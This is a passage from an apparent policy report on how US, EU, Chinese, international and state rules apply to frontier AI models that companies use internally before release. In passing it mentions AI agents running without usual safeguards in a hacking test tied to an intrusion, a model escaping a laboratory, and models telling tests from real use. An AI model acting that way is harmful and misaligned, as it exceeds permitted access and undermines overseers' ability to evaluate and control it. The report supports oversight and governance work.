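The voluntary framework is unpublished, and its test and threshold for covered models are classified. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) appeared in August. In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

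Allies learn something from testing models when developers let them. Anthropic worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) says that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access beforehand, although similar American organisations had it. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The difference shows how far a foreign evaluator's access depends on each company's choice, or on unpublished American conditions.

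Export controls can also obstruct foreign oversight directly, because an evaluator in London or Athens is a foreign person. When the June letter arrived, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to Anthropic's programme for testing Mythos. It then learned that it would not get access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an earlier preview version, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (2026) recounts that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. If Commerce placed similar controls on an unreleased model, a foreign inspector would need an American licence before examining it, even if the developer cooperated fully.

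The Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could keep an ally's hospitals and banks connected to a model they already use. To help with internal deployment, it would have to cover models that the developer has not offered to anyone, and developers have no general duty to disclose those models even to the American government.

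## The EU AI Act and China's rules on AI that a company uses itself

The European Union's AI Act binds American developers and may apply before they release anything. Its duties can begin when a company sells an AI system in the Union or puts one to its own use there. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a frontier developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research. China's 2023 rules explicitly exclude such use.

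*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary that first appeared in December 2025, is the fullest treatment of whether the Act covers AI that a company uses itself. Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report on internal deployment, goes through the provisions that support each side. He favours a reading that would cover most internal deployment in the Union, but still calls the question open.

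### Own use in the Union

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is the tool a company builds around a model, with software that feeds the model inputs and lets it act. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies, wherever they are based, that place either of these on the Union market or put a *system* into service there. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that amendments made in July 2026 did not change this wording.

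Placing a product on the market means first making it available on the Union market. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", so it can happen without any customer. The developer decides the intended purpose, which can be in-house research. Pistillo infers that a developer puts an internal system into service when it makes the system available to staff in a European office.

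Two more clauses of Article 2(1) could matter. Clause (b) covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. A foreign developer's European staff could qualify if they use a coding agent that colleagues built overseas. Clause (c) covers developers and users outside the Union if people in the Union use the system's output.

These routes cover only AI systems, which limits their value. Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI research is not on the list. The duties that address the dangers of internal deployment apply to models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that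 a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Article 2 applies the rules on models to providers that place them on the market, and does not mention putting models into service. The dispute over unreleased frontier models is therefore mostly about whether a model can be on the market when no customer has it.

### How an unreleased model could count as on the market

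Pistillo's preferred answer relies on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model's weights can't do research alone. They need access to the company's code, permission to run programs and a way to start training runs, and adding these turns the model into a system. A developer that gives this system to its European staff puts it into service, so the model counts as being on the market even though nobody outside the company has used it. Kwon and Casper follow the same reasoning and expect it to cover most general-purpose models that companies use operationally in-house.

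The next sentence of the recital undoes much of this by exempting a developer's own model "in any case" when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote. A recital guides the reading of a law and cannot override its articles, but that does little to help his argument, because the rule he needs is in the same recital as the exemption.

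The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary forms of release, such as a download or a chatbot, but one is use for internal processes. Pistillo quotes that example to support his reading but leaves out its conditions. According to the Commission's FAQ, the processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

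The answer may depend on whether AI research is "essential" for providing a product. A model that screens every request to a public chatbot probably is essential, but a model that writes the training code for next year's chatbot is a harder case. The Commission could argue that the next product would not exist, or would arrive much later, without that work. The company could reply that it is already providing its current product, and that people could write the code. That reply gets weaker as automation advances, because a developer that tells investors its models do most of its research will struggle to convince the Commission that those models are inessential. The law firm guide Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* takes a narrower view of the Act's scope. Its answer to whether the Act applies to models used only internally is "Generally, no", subject to the same two conditions.

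Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market", under which a developer could place a model on the market by supplying it to its own staff. He bases this on the Act's definition of making a product available, which is supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and on an EU deforestation regulation that counts use in a trader's own business as commercial. He concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

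His stronger argument concerns the consequences of leaving internal general-purpose models, and the systems built on them, out of the Act. The Act would then cover a developer's weaker in-house tools but not its most capable ones. However, he notes that some lawyers regard the duties on models as a lighter version of those on systems, so the legislators may have meant to require less of model developers.

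### The exemptions for research

Even if internal use can bring a model under the Act, the Act has exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters relied on an exemption of this kind in doubting that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Pistillo reads the Article 2(8) exemption as ending when the model is first deployed, whether internally or externally, so training and testing before then would stay outside the Act.

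This makes it less clear whether the exemption covered the OpenAI prototype. The hacking exercise was a test, but a small number of OpenAI staff used the model for internal research. If any of them were in the Union and had started before the test, OpenAI had arguably put the model into service by then, which would have ended the exemption. Pistillo's reading also depends on testing ending and use beginning on a particular day, which may not happen.

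Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems that a developer has "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that an automated AI researcher serves only that purpose. But Pistillo argues that a general-purpose model rarely has a sole purpose, and that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is no longer excluded once the developer puts the system into service. Research meant to produce a better model for sale is product-oriented.

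The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. Pistillo would therefore judge AI research by its scale and purpose. He would exempt most research into the computations inside a model, as well as research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study that behaviour. He would treat research into using the company's graphics chips more efficiently as product-oriented.

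He acknowledges weak points in this comparison. Scale is an unreliable way to identify scientific research, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also unreliable, because a learning method that a model discovers in an open-ended study this year may be the basis of a product next year.

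Pistillo also leaves open what happens when a company builds a special-purpose research system around a general-purpose model, as it could well do for an automated AI researcher. If the system's purpose decides the matter, the company would only need to show that its research is scientific, and many people at AI companies could sincerely make that case.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is a further obstacle because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying writes in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that this exclusion now looks fatal, because it appears to cover OpenAI's prototype. Pistillo again relies on Recital 97, arguing that the exclusion no longer applies if building the model into a working system counts as placing it on the market.

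He reconciles all these provisions by applying them at different stages. The Act does not apply while a developer is building and testing a model. Once the developer puts the model to work in the Union as part of a system, the Act covers both the model and the system, unless the developer built and uses them only for science. This reading is coherent and gives each article an effect, but it depends on the Court of Justice interpreting the exemption for internal processes narrowly, which the text does not require. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that companies cannot assume an in-house model is outside the Act.

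### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show they meet their duties for models by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

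The Code's safety chapter deals with internal use more fully than the Act does. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and may continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include a signatory's own use. Because the Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, signatories must evaluate the models covered by the Code for that ability.

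Pistillo points out that the Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes. If a developer sells a model in Europe, its duties also cover the earlier months when only its staff had the model. If it never sells the model, whether those duties apply depends on how Recital 97 is read, which is unsettled.

The AI Office also learns the details late. Suppose a signatory starts using a model internally in January and puts it on the European market in July. It should assess the risks in January, but Kwon and Casper find that the detailed Model Report, with its test results and description of what the model can do, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Until July, the Office would mainly have the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level account of its procedures, and any reports of serious incidents. If the company decided in June to keep the model in-house,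 the Office might never receive more than that.

The Office could still learn something about unreleased models from reports on released ones. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. It must also describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If an official reads that another model will generate training data, they can ask which one, a question the Office would not otherwise know to ask. This depends on the company writing a report specific enough to prompt the question.

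One duty begins during training, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and never adopted. Notification would give the Commission early warning of powerful internal models if the duty covered all of them, but the Commission's FAQ describes it as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". Under that description, a developer with no plans to sell a model in the EU would not have to notify the Commission about it.

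### A Californian company with a Dublin office

Suppose an American company trains a model well above the threshold and never releases it. It builds the model into a research agent that designs experiments and writes training code in a Californian data centre. The company sells older models in Europe and has an office in Dublin.

If everyone who uses the agent or its results is in California, the Act probably does not apply to the agent, because the company does not use it in the Union, it has no deployer there, and its output is not used there. The Commission could argue that the agent's research is essential to the products the company sells in Europe, and that this places the model on the Union market. It could also argue that the agent's output reaches Europe inside the next commercial model, which was trained with the agent's code. The second argument is too broad, since it would extend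 the Act to almost every coding tool whose work ends up in software sold in Europe.

Suppose the company gives ten engineers in Dublin access to the agent. It is then supplying a system for its own use in the Union, and the engineers are using it there. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market, and the duties on systemic risk apply. The company's best defence would be that the engineers' use is a purely internal process.

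In another version, the Dublin engineers have no access to the agent but receive its experimental results each week and use them in their own work. This is close to one of Pistillo's examples. The Act arguably covers the system under clause (c), because people in the Union are using its output. It is less clear that the Act also covers the model. For that, Recital 97 requires the company to have put the system into service, which the Act defines by reference to use in the Union, and the company runs the system in California.

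| Facts | Is the system covered? | Do the duties on models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, servers and results all stay in California | Probably not | Probably not, unless the research is essential to a product sold in the EU |
| Dublin staff receive results but have no access | Arguably, because they use its output in the Union | Doubtful |
| Dublin staff use the agent | Probably, as own use in the Union | Arguably, through Recital 97, unless the process is purely internal |
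| Dublin staff use a model built only for scientific study | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| The company sells the model in the EU | Yes | Yes, including for the earlier internal use |

The company can move from the third row to the first by closing ten accounts. The same model would still do the same research in California, with the same chance of theft or escape. Like the American export controls on foreign staff, the Act would regulate who has access and where they are, which have little to do with how dangerous the research is.

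The location of any harm might also matter little. If the agent broke into a hospital's servers in Lyon, the break-in would not obviously count as placing the model on the market. The Commission might argue that the company's internal process had affected the rights of people in the Union, which is one of the conditions in its guidelines. Even if that argument succeeded, the duties would begin only after the damage had occurred.

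### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to try informal talks with developers before using its formal powers.

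The AI Office used those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's article. Virkkunen said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Those subjects could include much of what a company does internally. But a company can answer the questions without accepting that the Act covers its unreleased models, so the requests do not settle whether it does.

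When asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall does little about an unreleased model. Requiring safety measures or threatening a fine would be more useful, but the Commission must show that the Act applies to do either.

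The Commission would also struggle to check what a company tells it. A 2026 European Union regulation sets out how the Commission can get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These procedures help once the Commission knows that a model exists. It cannot send inspectors into a Californian data centre without American consent, so it would have to rely on the developer's cooperation, which the developer has a reason to give if it wants to keep selling in Europe. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

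Clearer guidance on the AI Act's research exemptions would cost less than a court case. The Commission planned several sets of guidelines for 2026, mostly on high-risk systems. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, companies and researchers have also asked the Commission to explain how the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, including for pre-clinical research and product development. A sentence on whether using a model to build its commercial successor counts as scientific research would resolve more uncertainty for frontier developers than most of the planned documents.

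### China's exclusion of internal use

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The draft published in April 2023 did not contain this exclusion.

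The same distinction applies to the filing system. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national regulator. The CAC publishes the names of services that complete the process and had counted 302 by the end of 2024.

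The tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells its users. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample from it. The document also urges providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but sets no test for these behaviours.

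Suppose a developer in Hangzhou uses an unreleased model to design its next chatbot. The developer files the chatbot at launch but doesn't have to file the unreleased model, and the regulator reviews the chatbot's answers rather than the model that helped build it. A foreign government reading the CAC's lists would learn which services the Chinese public can use but nothing about which models the laboratories are using internally.

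Other Chinese rules do apply to research. Measures on science and technology ethics, which took effect in December 2023, require organisations to set up review committees if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. This requirement applies long before a system is offered to the public. But each committee belongs to the organisation whose research it reviews, and the measures were not written for automated AI research.

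The central government now plans to regulate more than public services. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. A life cycle ordinarily includes training and testing, so such standards could apply well before a filing. The announcement leaves open whether they will cover internal use. Many Chinese standards are only recommendations, and a binding one would need to rest on a law with a wider scope than the Interim Measures. Even life-cycle standards could miss internal use, since the duties in the EU's Code also cover the whole life of a model but may not apply to a model that never reaches the market.

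In his article on Huxiu, Zhang Ying says he expects regulators to develop something like a "quasi-provider" category, for companies that have duties during training and testing before they offer anything to the market. He advises Chinese companies to start monitoring models' reasoning, isolating their test networks and reporting security incidents now. The forecast is one commentator's view, and it draws more on European and American developments than on Chinese ones.

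### The two triggers compared

China's rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. This test is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a service has launched, but it plainly doesn't cover internal deployment. The EU AI Act applies when AI is placed on the Union market or used in the Union. That may include internal deployment, but a company's lawyers can dispute nearly every step of the argument, and only the company knows the deciding facts, such as which office has access to which model.

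The EU AI Act and China's rules both depend on territory. If an American developer lets only its staff in California use its best model, and a Chinese developer does the same with its staff in Hangzhou, China's rules cover neither case, and the EU AI Act probably doesn't either. The EU has some leverage over such companies because they sell products in Europe, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic answer its letters. China has no comparable leverage over those two because neither offers its models in mainland China.

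## International pledges and treaties: Seoul, the G7 and the Council of Europe

A government that wants a say over AI research in another country needs an agreement with that country or with the companies. Governments and companies have reached several since 2023. Unlike most product law, which begins at release, the main texts also cover development, and some of their wording fits internal deployment fairly well. The larger gap is in reporting and checking, because companies owe outsiders few reports before release and no text gives a foreign government a way to find out whether a company has kept its commitments.

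### What "deployment" means in the two voluntary texts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about severe risks. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models that Hugging Face's analysts turned to after the July intrusion. The UK and South Korea announced the commitments together (UK government, 2024), and the UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

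AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Under the commitments, a company should not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below these thresholds.

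The commitments do not define "deploy". A software engineer would say that a company deploys a program when its own staff start relying on it, but AI companies often use the word for a launch to customers. In the engineer's sense, a company has to assess a model before its researchers use it for their work. If deployment means a launch, neither the promise about training nor the promise about deployment specifically covers internal use. The general promise to assess risks across the lifecycle still applies, but the company can choose when to make the assessment.

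A company would find it harder to argue that an unreleased model is not "frontier AI". The commitments use that term for any general-purpose model, on sale or not, that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and a model better than any on the market is the clearest example.

The promise about development also covers part of the research loop under either reading. If a company uses an unreleased model to write the training code for that model's successor, the company is developing the successor, so it has to keep the successor's risks below its thresholds. It remains unclear when the company has to assess the model that writes the code.

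The G7 group of large democracies had adopted its own voluntary text, the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, on 30 October 2023. Its wording favours the engineer's reading, in which deployment covers more than release. Under the code, developers should manage risks before and during a system's "deployment and placement on the market", and the second half of that phrase would add little if deployment meant only release. Another passage covers weaknesses found "after deployment including placement on the market", which treats placement on the market as one kind of deployment. This wording is suggestive but not conclusive, because diplomatic texts are often redundant and the code applies to each stage of the lifecycle only "when and as applicable".

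The G7 code also lists, among the risks that developers should test for, models making copies of themselves or "training other models". In 2023 this was mostly a worry about the future, but training other models is now part of what OpenAI's automated research intern is for. The later Seoul commitments do not mention this risk and leave each company to decide which severe risks to set thresholds for.

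### Research on systems "not yet made available for use"

The Seoul and G7 texts are not binding, but the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU with members across the continent, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China, took part in the negotiations, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

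The convention covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters meant this to include everything from a system's design to its retirement, whoever does the work. But Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use".

Article 3(3) exempts research on an unfinished system. Whether this covers an automated AI researcher depends largely on which system is meant. Suppose a company gives its staff an unreleased model and they use it to design a new one. Research on the new model is exempt because nobody can use that model yet. But the older model is already in daily use, and it is hard to read the article as exempting a working system that is used for research.

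The company could reply that making a system available means supplying it to someone else. The explanatory report gives this some support, because its list of lifecycle stages groups "supply" with making a system available and lists deployment separately, as the next stage. But Article 16 requires states to make developers test systems, where appropriate, before making them available "for first use", and it doesn't mention customers or a market. The explanatory report is also not an authoritative interpretation, as its opening makes clear. The better reading is probably that regular use by staff ends the exemption, but a government could defend the company's narrower reading.

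The exemption does not cover research on an unavailable system if the company tests it in a way that has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention could therefore apply before anyone suffers harm, whereas most of California's categories of reportable incident require actual harm. OpenAI's hacking test could plausibly qualify, because agents skilled at hacking and running without the usual safeguards could have taken people's private data. A test that could only crash another company's servers would be harder to describe as a threat to human rights.

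The drafters also intended that if a company later makes a system available, the convention should in principle cover how the company designed and developed it. Release has a similar effect under the EU AI Act. A model that the company only uses internally might never be covered, unless use by its own staff counts as making it available.

Three other features weaken the convention as a check on AI companies:

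- **National security.** States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, and national defence is outside it entirely. Systems with both security and civilian uses stay covered as far as their other purposes go. But a government that came to see automated AI research as a security matter could put a lot of a laboratory's work beyond the treaty. The United States has already given the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are capable enough for its voluntary checks.
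- **Private companies.** The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. According to the explanatory report, this does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough. A state might therefore try to meet its treaty duty by pointing to a pledge like the one from Seoul.
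- **Ratification.** The convention binds only the states and organisations that ratify it, and signing is not ratifying. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) belong to a proposal of 3 June 2025 that the EU should conclude the convention, its equivalent of ratifying. Nine months after Vilnius, then, the EU had still to join. Unless the United States ratifies too, the treaty puts no duty on the government best placed to oversee OpenAI and Anthropic.

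The convention is a framework, and its preamble allows for later agreements on specific issues. The states that join it could adopt an agreement on internal deployment without renegotiating the convention itself.

### What companies and governments have to report

The texts' provisions on informing outsiders either apply only when a model is released or have no definite trigger. The G7 code asks companies for public reports on "all new significant releases", covering the tests they ran, the system's limits and its effects on safety and society. This request does not cover models that a company keeps in-house.

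Under a broader part of the G7 code, companies should share information about safety risks and dangerous capabilities across the lifecycle, including with public authorities, but only "as appropriate". They should also share information about attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards. In the OECD principles on which the code builds, AI actors are people and organisations, not systems like OpenAI's agents, so the drafters were probably thinking of human attackers.

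The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework for the G7 code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. A company could use its answers to explain how it handles unreleased models, but readers would have no independent way to check the explanation.

The Seoul companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still give more detailed information to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, pairs this clause with the promise to assess models before and during training. Together, they imply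 that a government could learn about a model before the company has finished it. But the commitments do not specify what the company should send or when.

The term "home government" matters a great deal to other countries. It means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China for Zhipu. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, but Google made the promise, so Britain is not its home government. A company may treat a foreign government or its testing institute as a trusted actor, as several have done with Britain's AI Security Institute, but it can also stop doing so.

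The Council of Europe's convention requires each government that joins to report to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports describe the measures the government has taken and need not mention any particular company or model.

Article 25(2) of the convention is more useful because it requires governments to exchange information, where appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that have "arisen in research contexts". This duty applies despite the research exemption. If the British government learned that an unreleased model had tried to escape a laboratory in London, it might have to tell the other members even if the research itself was exempt. But a government can share only what it knows, and the convention does not directly require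 companies to tell their governments anything. The circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe therefore also arises at the level of states.

Companies understandably do most of their reporting around release. Describing a product they are about to sell reveals little, but from a public report six months earlier, rivals could learn what was coming and thieves could learn what was worth stealing. These are weak objections to a confidential report to a government with good security. They are stronger objections to sending the report to every government that might be affected, and an international reporting system would have to address them.

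### Checking whether companies keep their promises

Companies have a reasonably good record on the Seoul promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. In March, METR (2025) examined nine policies that had appeared since its earlier analysis and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

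The elements METR looked for included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, measures to prevent misuse, and conditions for halting deployment plans. Securing weights is useful as soon as they exist, and the Seoul text specifically mentions unreleased ones. A promise to halt deployment has the same weakness as the Seoul text if the company does not say whether deployment includes use by its own staff. A policy could contain all four elements and still allow researchers to use a model that the company considers too dangerous to sell.

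The promise to assess models during training is much harder to check from outside. For example, OpenAI never intended to release its research prototype. If "deploy" means launch, OpenAI never had to make the assessment due before deployment, but if the word includes internal use, it owed one before a small number of its staff began using the prototype for research. The commitments do not settle which reading is right or name anyone who could ask to see the assessment. They also set no deadline for reporting incidents, so no Seoul promise clearly required anyone to be told about the weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion.

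Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company, which is closer to what the engineer's reading would require. The review shows that a signatory can assess a model at that point without stopping its research. But Anthropic conducted and disclosed the review voluntarily, and outsiders cannot tell how many other signatories do anything similar.

The convention goes further than the voluntary texts, at least within each country. Article 26 requires every member state to have an independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. An American or British body would check only what happens in its own country. The Conference of the Parties can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors.

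The countries at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in 2023, commissioned the series of scientific reports that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and the experts had full discretion over the content. They found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, and that testing before deployment had become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. So a company could keep the firmest of its Seoul promises, to assess a model before deploying it, and still miss a dangerous capability.

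The project is limited as a source on internal deployment because it summarizes existing evidence and has no power to demand records. If companies publish little about how they use unreleased models, its summary will contain little about it too, however good the experts are.

By September 2026, more than two years after Britain helped to launch the Seoul commitments, British politicians were asking whether voluntary promises were enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, raised the question in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She cited the Hugging Face intrusion and asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether the government was considering new legal duties.

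### The Manchester Compact

The British government has so far chosen to seek an international agreement first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a deal, with Britain as an "honest broker". At the UN General Assembly the same day, Burnham promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and openly.

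In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which reviews existing research, and a regular dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. Both include many countries that had no part in the Seoul or G7 texts, but neither can inspect a company or require it to report.

On 30 November Burnham named the British plan the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls for international agreement on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

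The announcement does not specify when any of these duties would begin. Burnham's main worry is that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. That would happen inside a company, with models that nobody outside has used, which suggests that the duties would need to begin well before release.

Prompt incident reporting is probably the easiest of the four to apply to internal use. Governments could define an incident by what the AI system did, such as escaping its test environment, whether or not the company had released it. Independent checks are harder to arrange because experts would need access to unreleased models, and someone would have to decide which countries' experts may have it. In June, American export controls kept the EU's cybersecurity agency from accessing Mythos, even though another version of the model was already on sale to the public.

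More detail should come from the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Its earlier work suggests that the standards will cover internal use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned in October that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". On the day of Burnham's announcement, it also published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, which discusses what evidence would help governments and the public to follow that work. The primer makes only cautious claims about how far and how fast the automation will go.

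In October the institute also said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hoped to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards. If that remains the approach, the Compact could have the right scope and still rely on companies to volunteer the information, as the Seoul commitments do.

The state of safety science also limits what inspectors could establish. In a briefing letter to Burnham, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors with full access to an unreleased model might still be unable to say that it was safe. They could confirm simpler facts, such as whether the model exists, what permissions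 it has and whether anyone monitors it. Most foreign governments have to rely on developers to volunteer such facts, so they would learn a good deal from even a modest inspection.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law. This order makes some sense because most of the leading developers are American, and a British statute would have limited power over research in California. The drawback is that Britain will enter the negotiations without a working example of the duties it wants others to accept, though it could have tried them out on Google DeepMind's laboratory in London.

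Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives the Compact a better starting point than the G7 code or the Council of Europe's convention, neither of which China helped negotiate. The two governments may be hardest to persuade on internal deployment, because each would be agreeing to let its rival learn something about models its own companies have not released.

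## California and New York laws that name internal use

Two American states have already enacted versions of some duties that Britain wants in the Manchester Compact. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) both require the largest developers to address the risks of using their models internally and to send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments. These duties apply whether or not the company sells the model. However, the agency gets only the company's own account, and neither law entitles a foreign government to read it.

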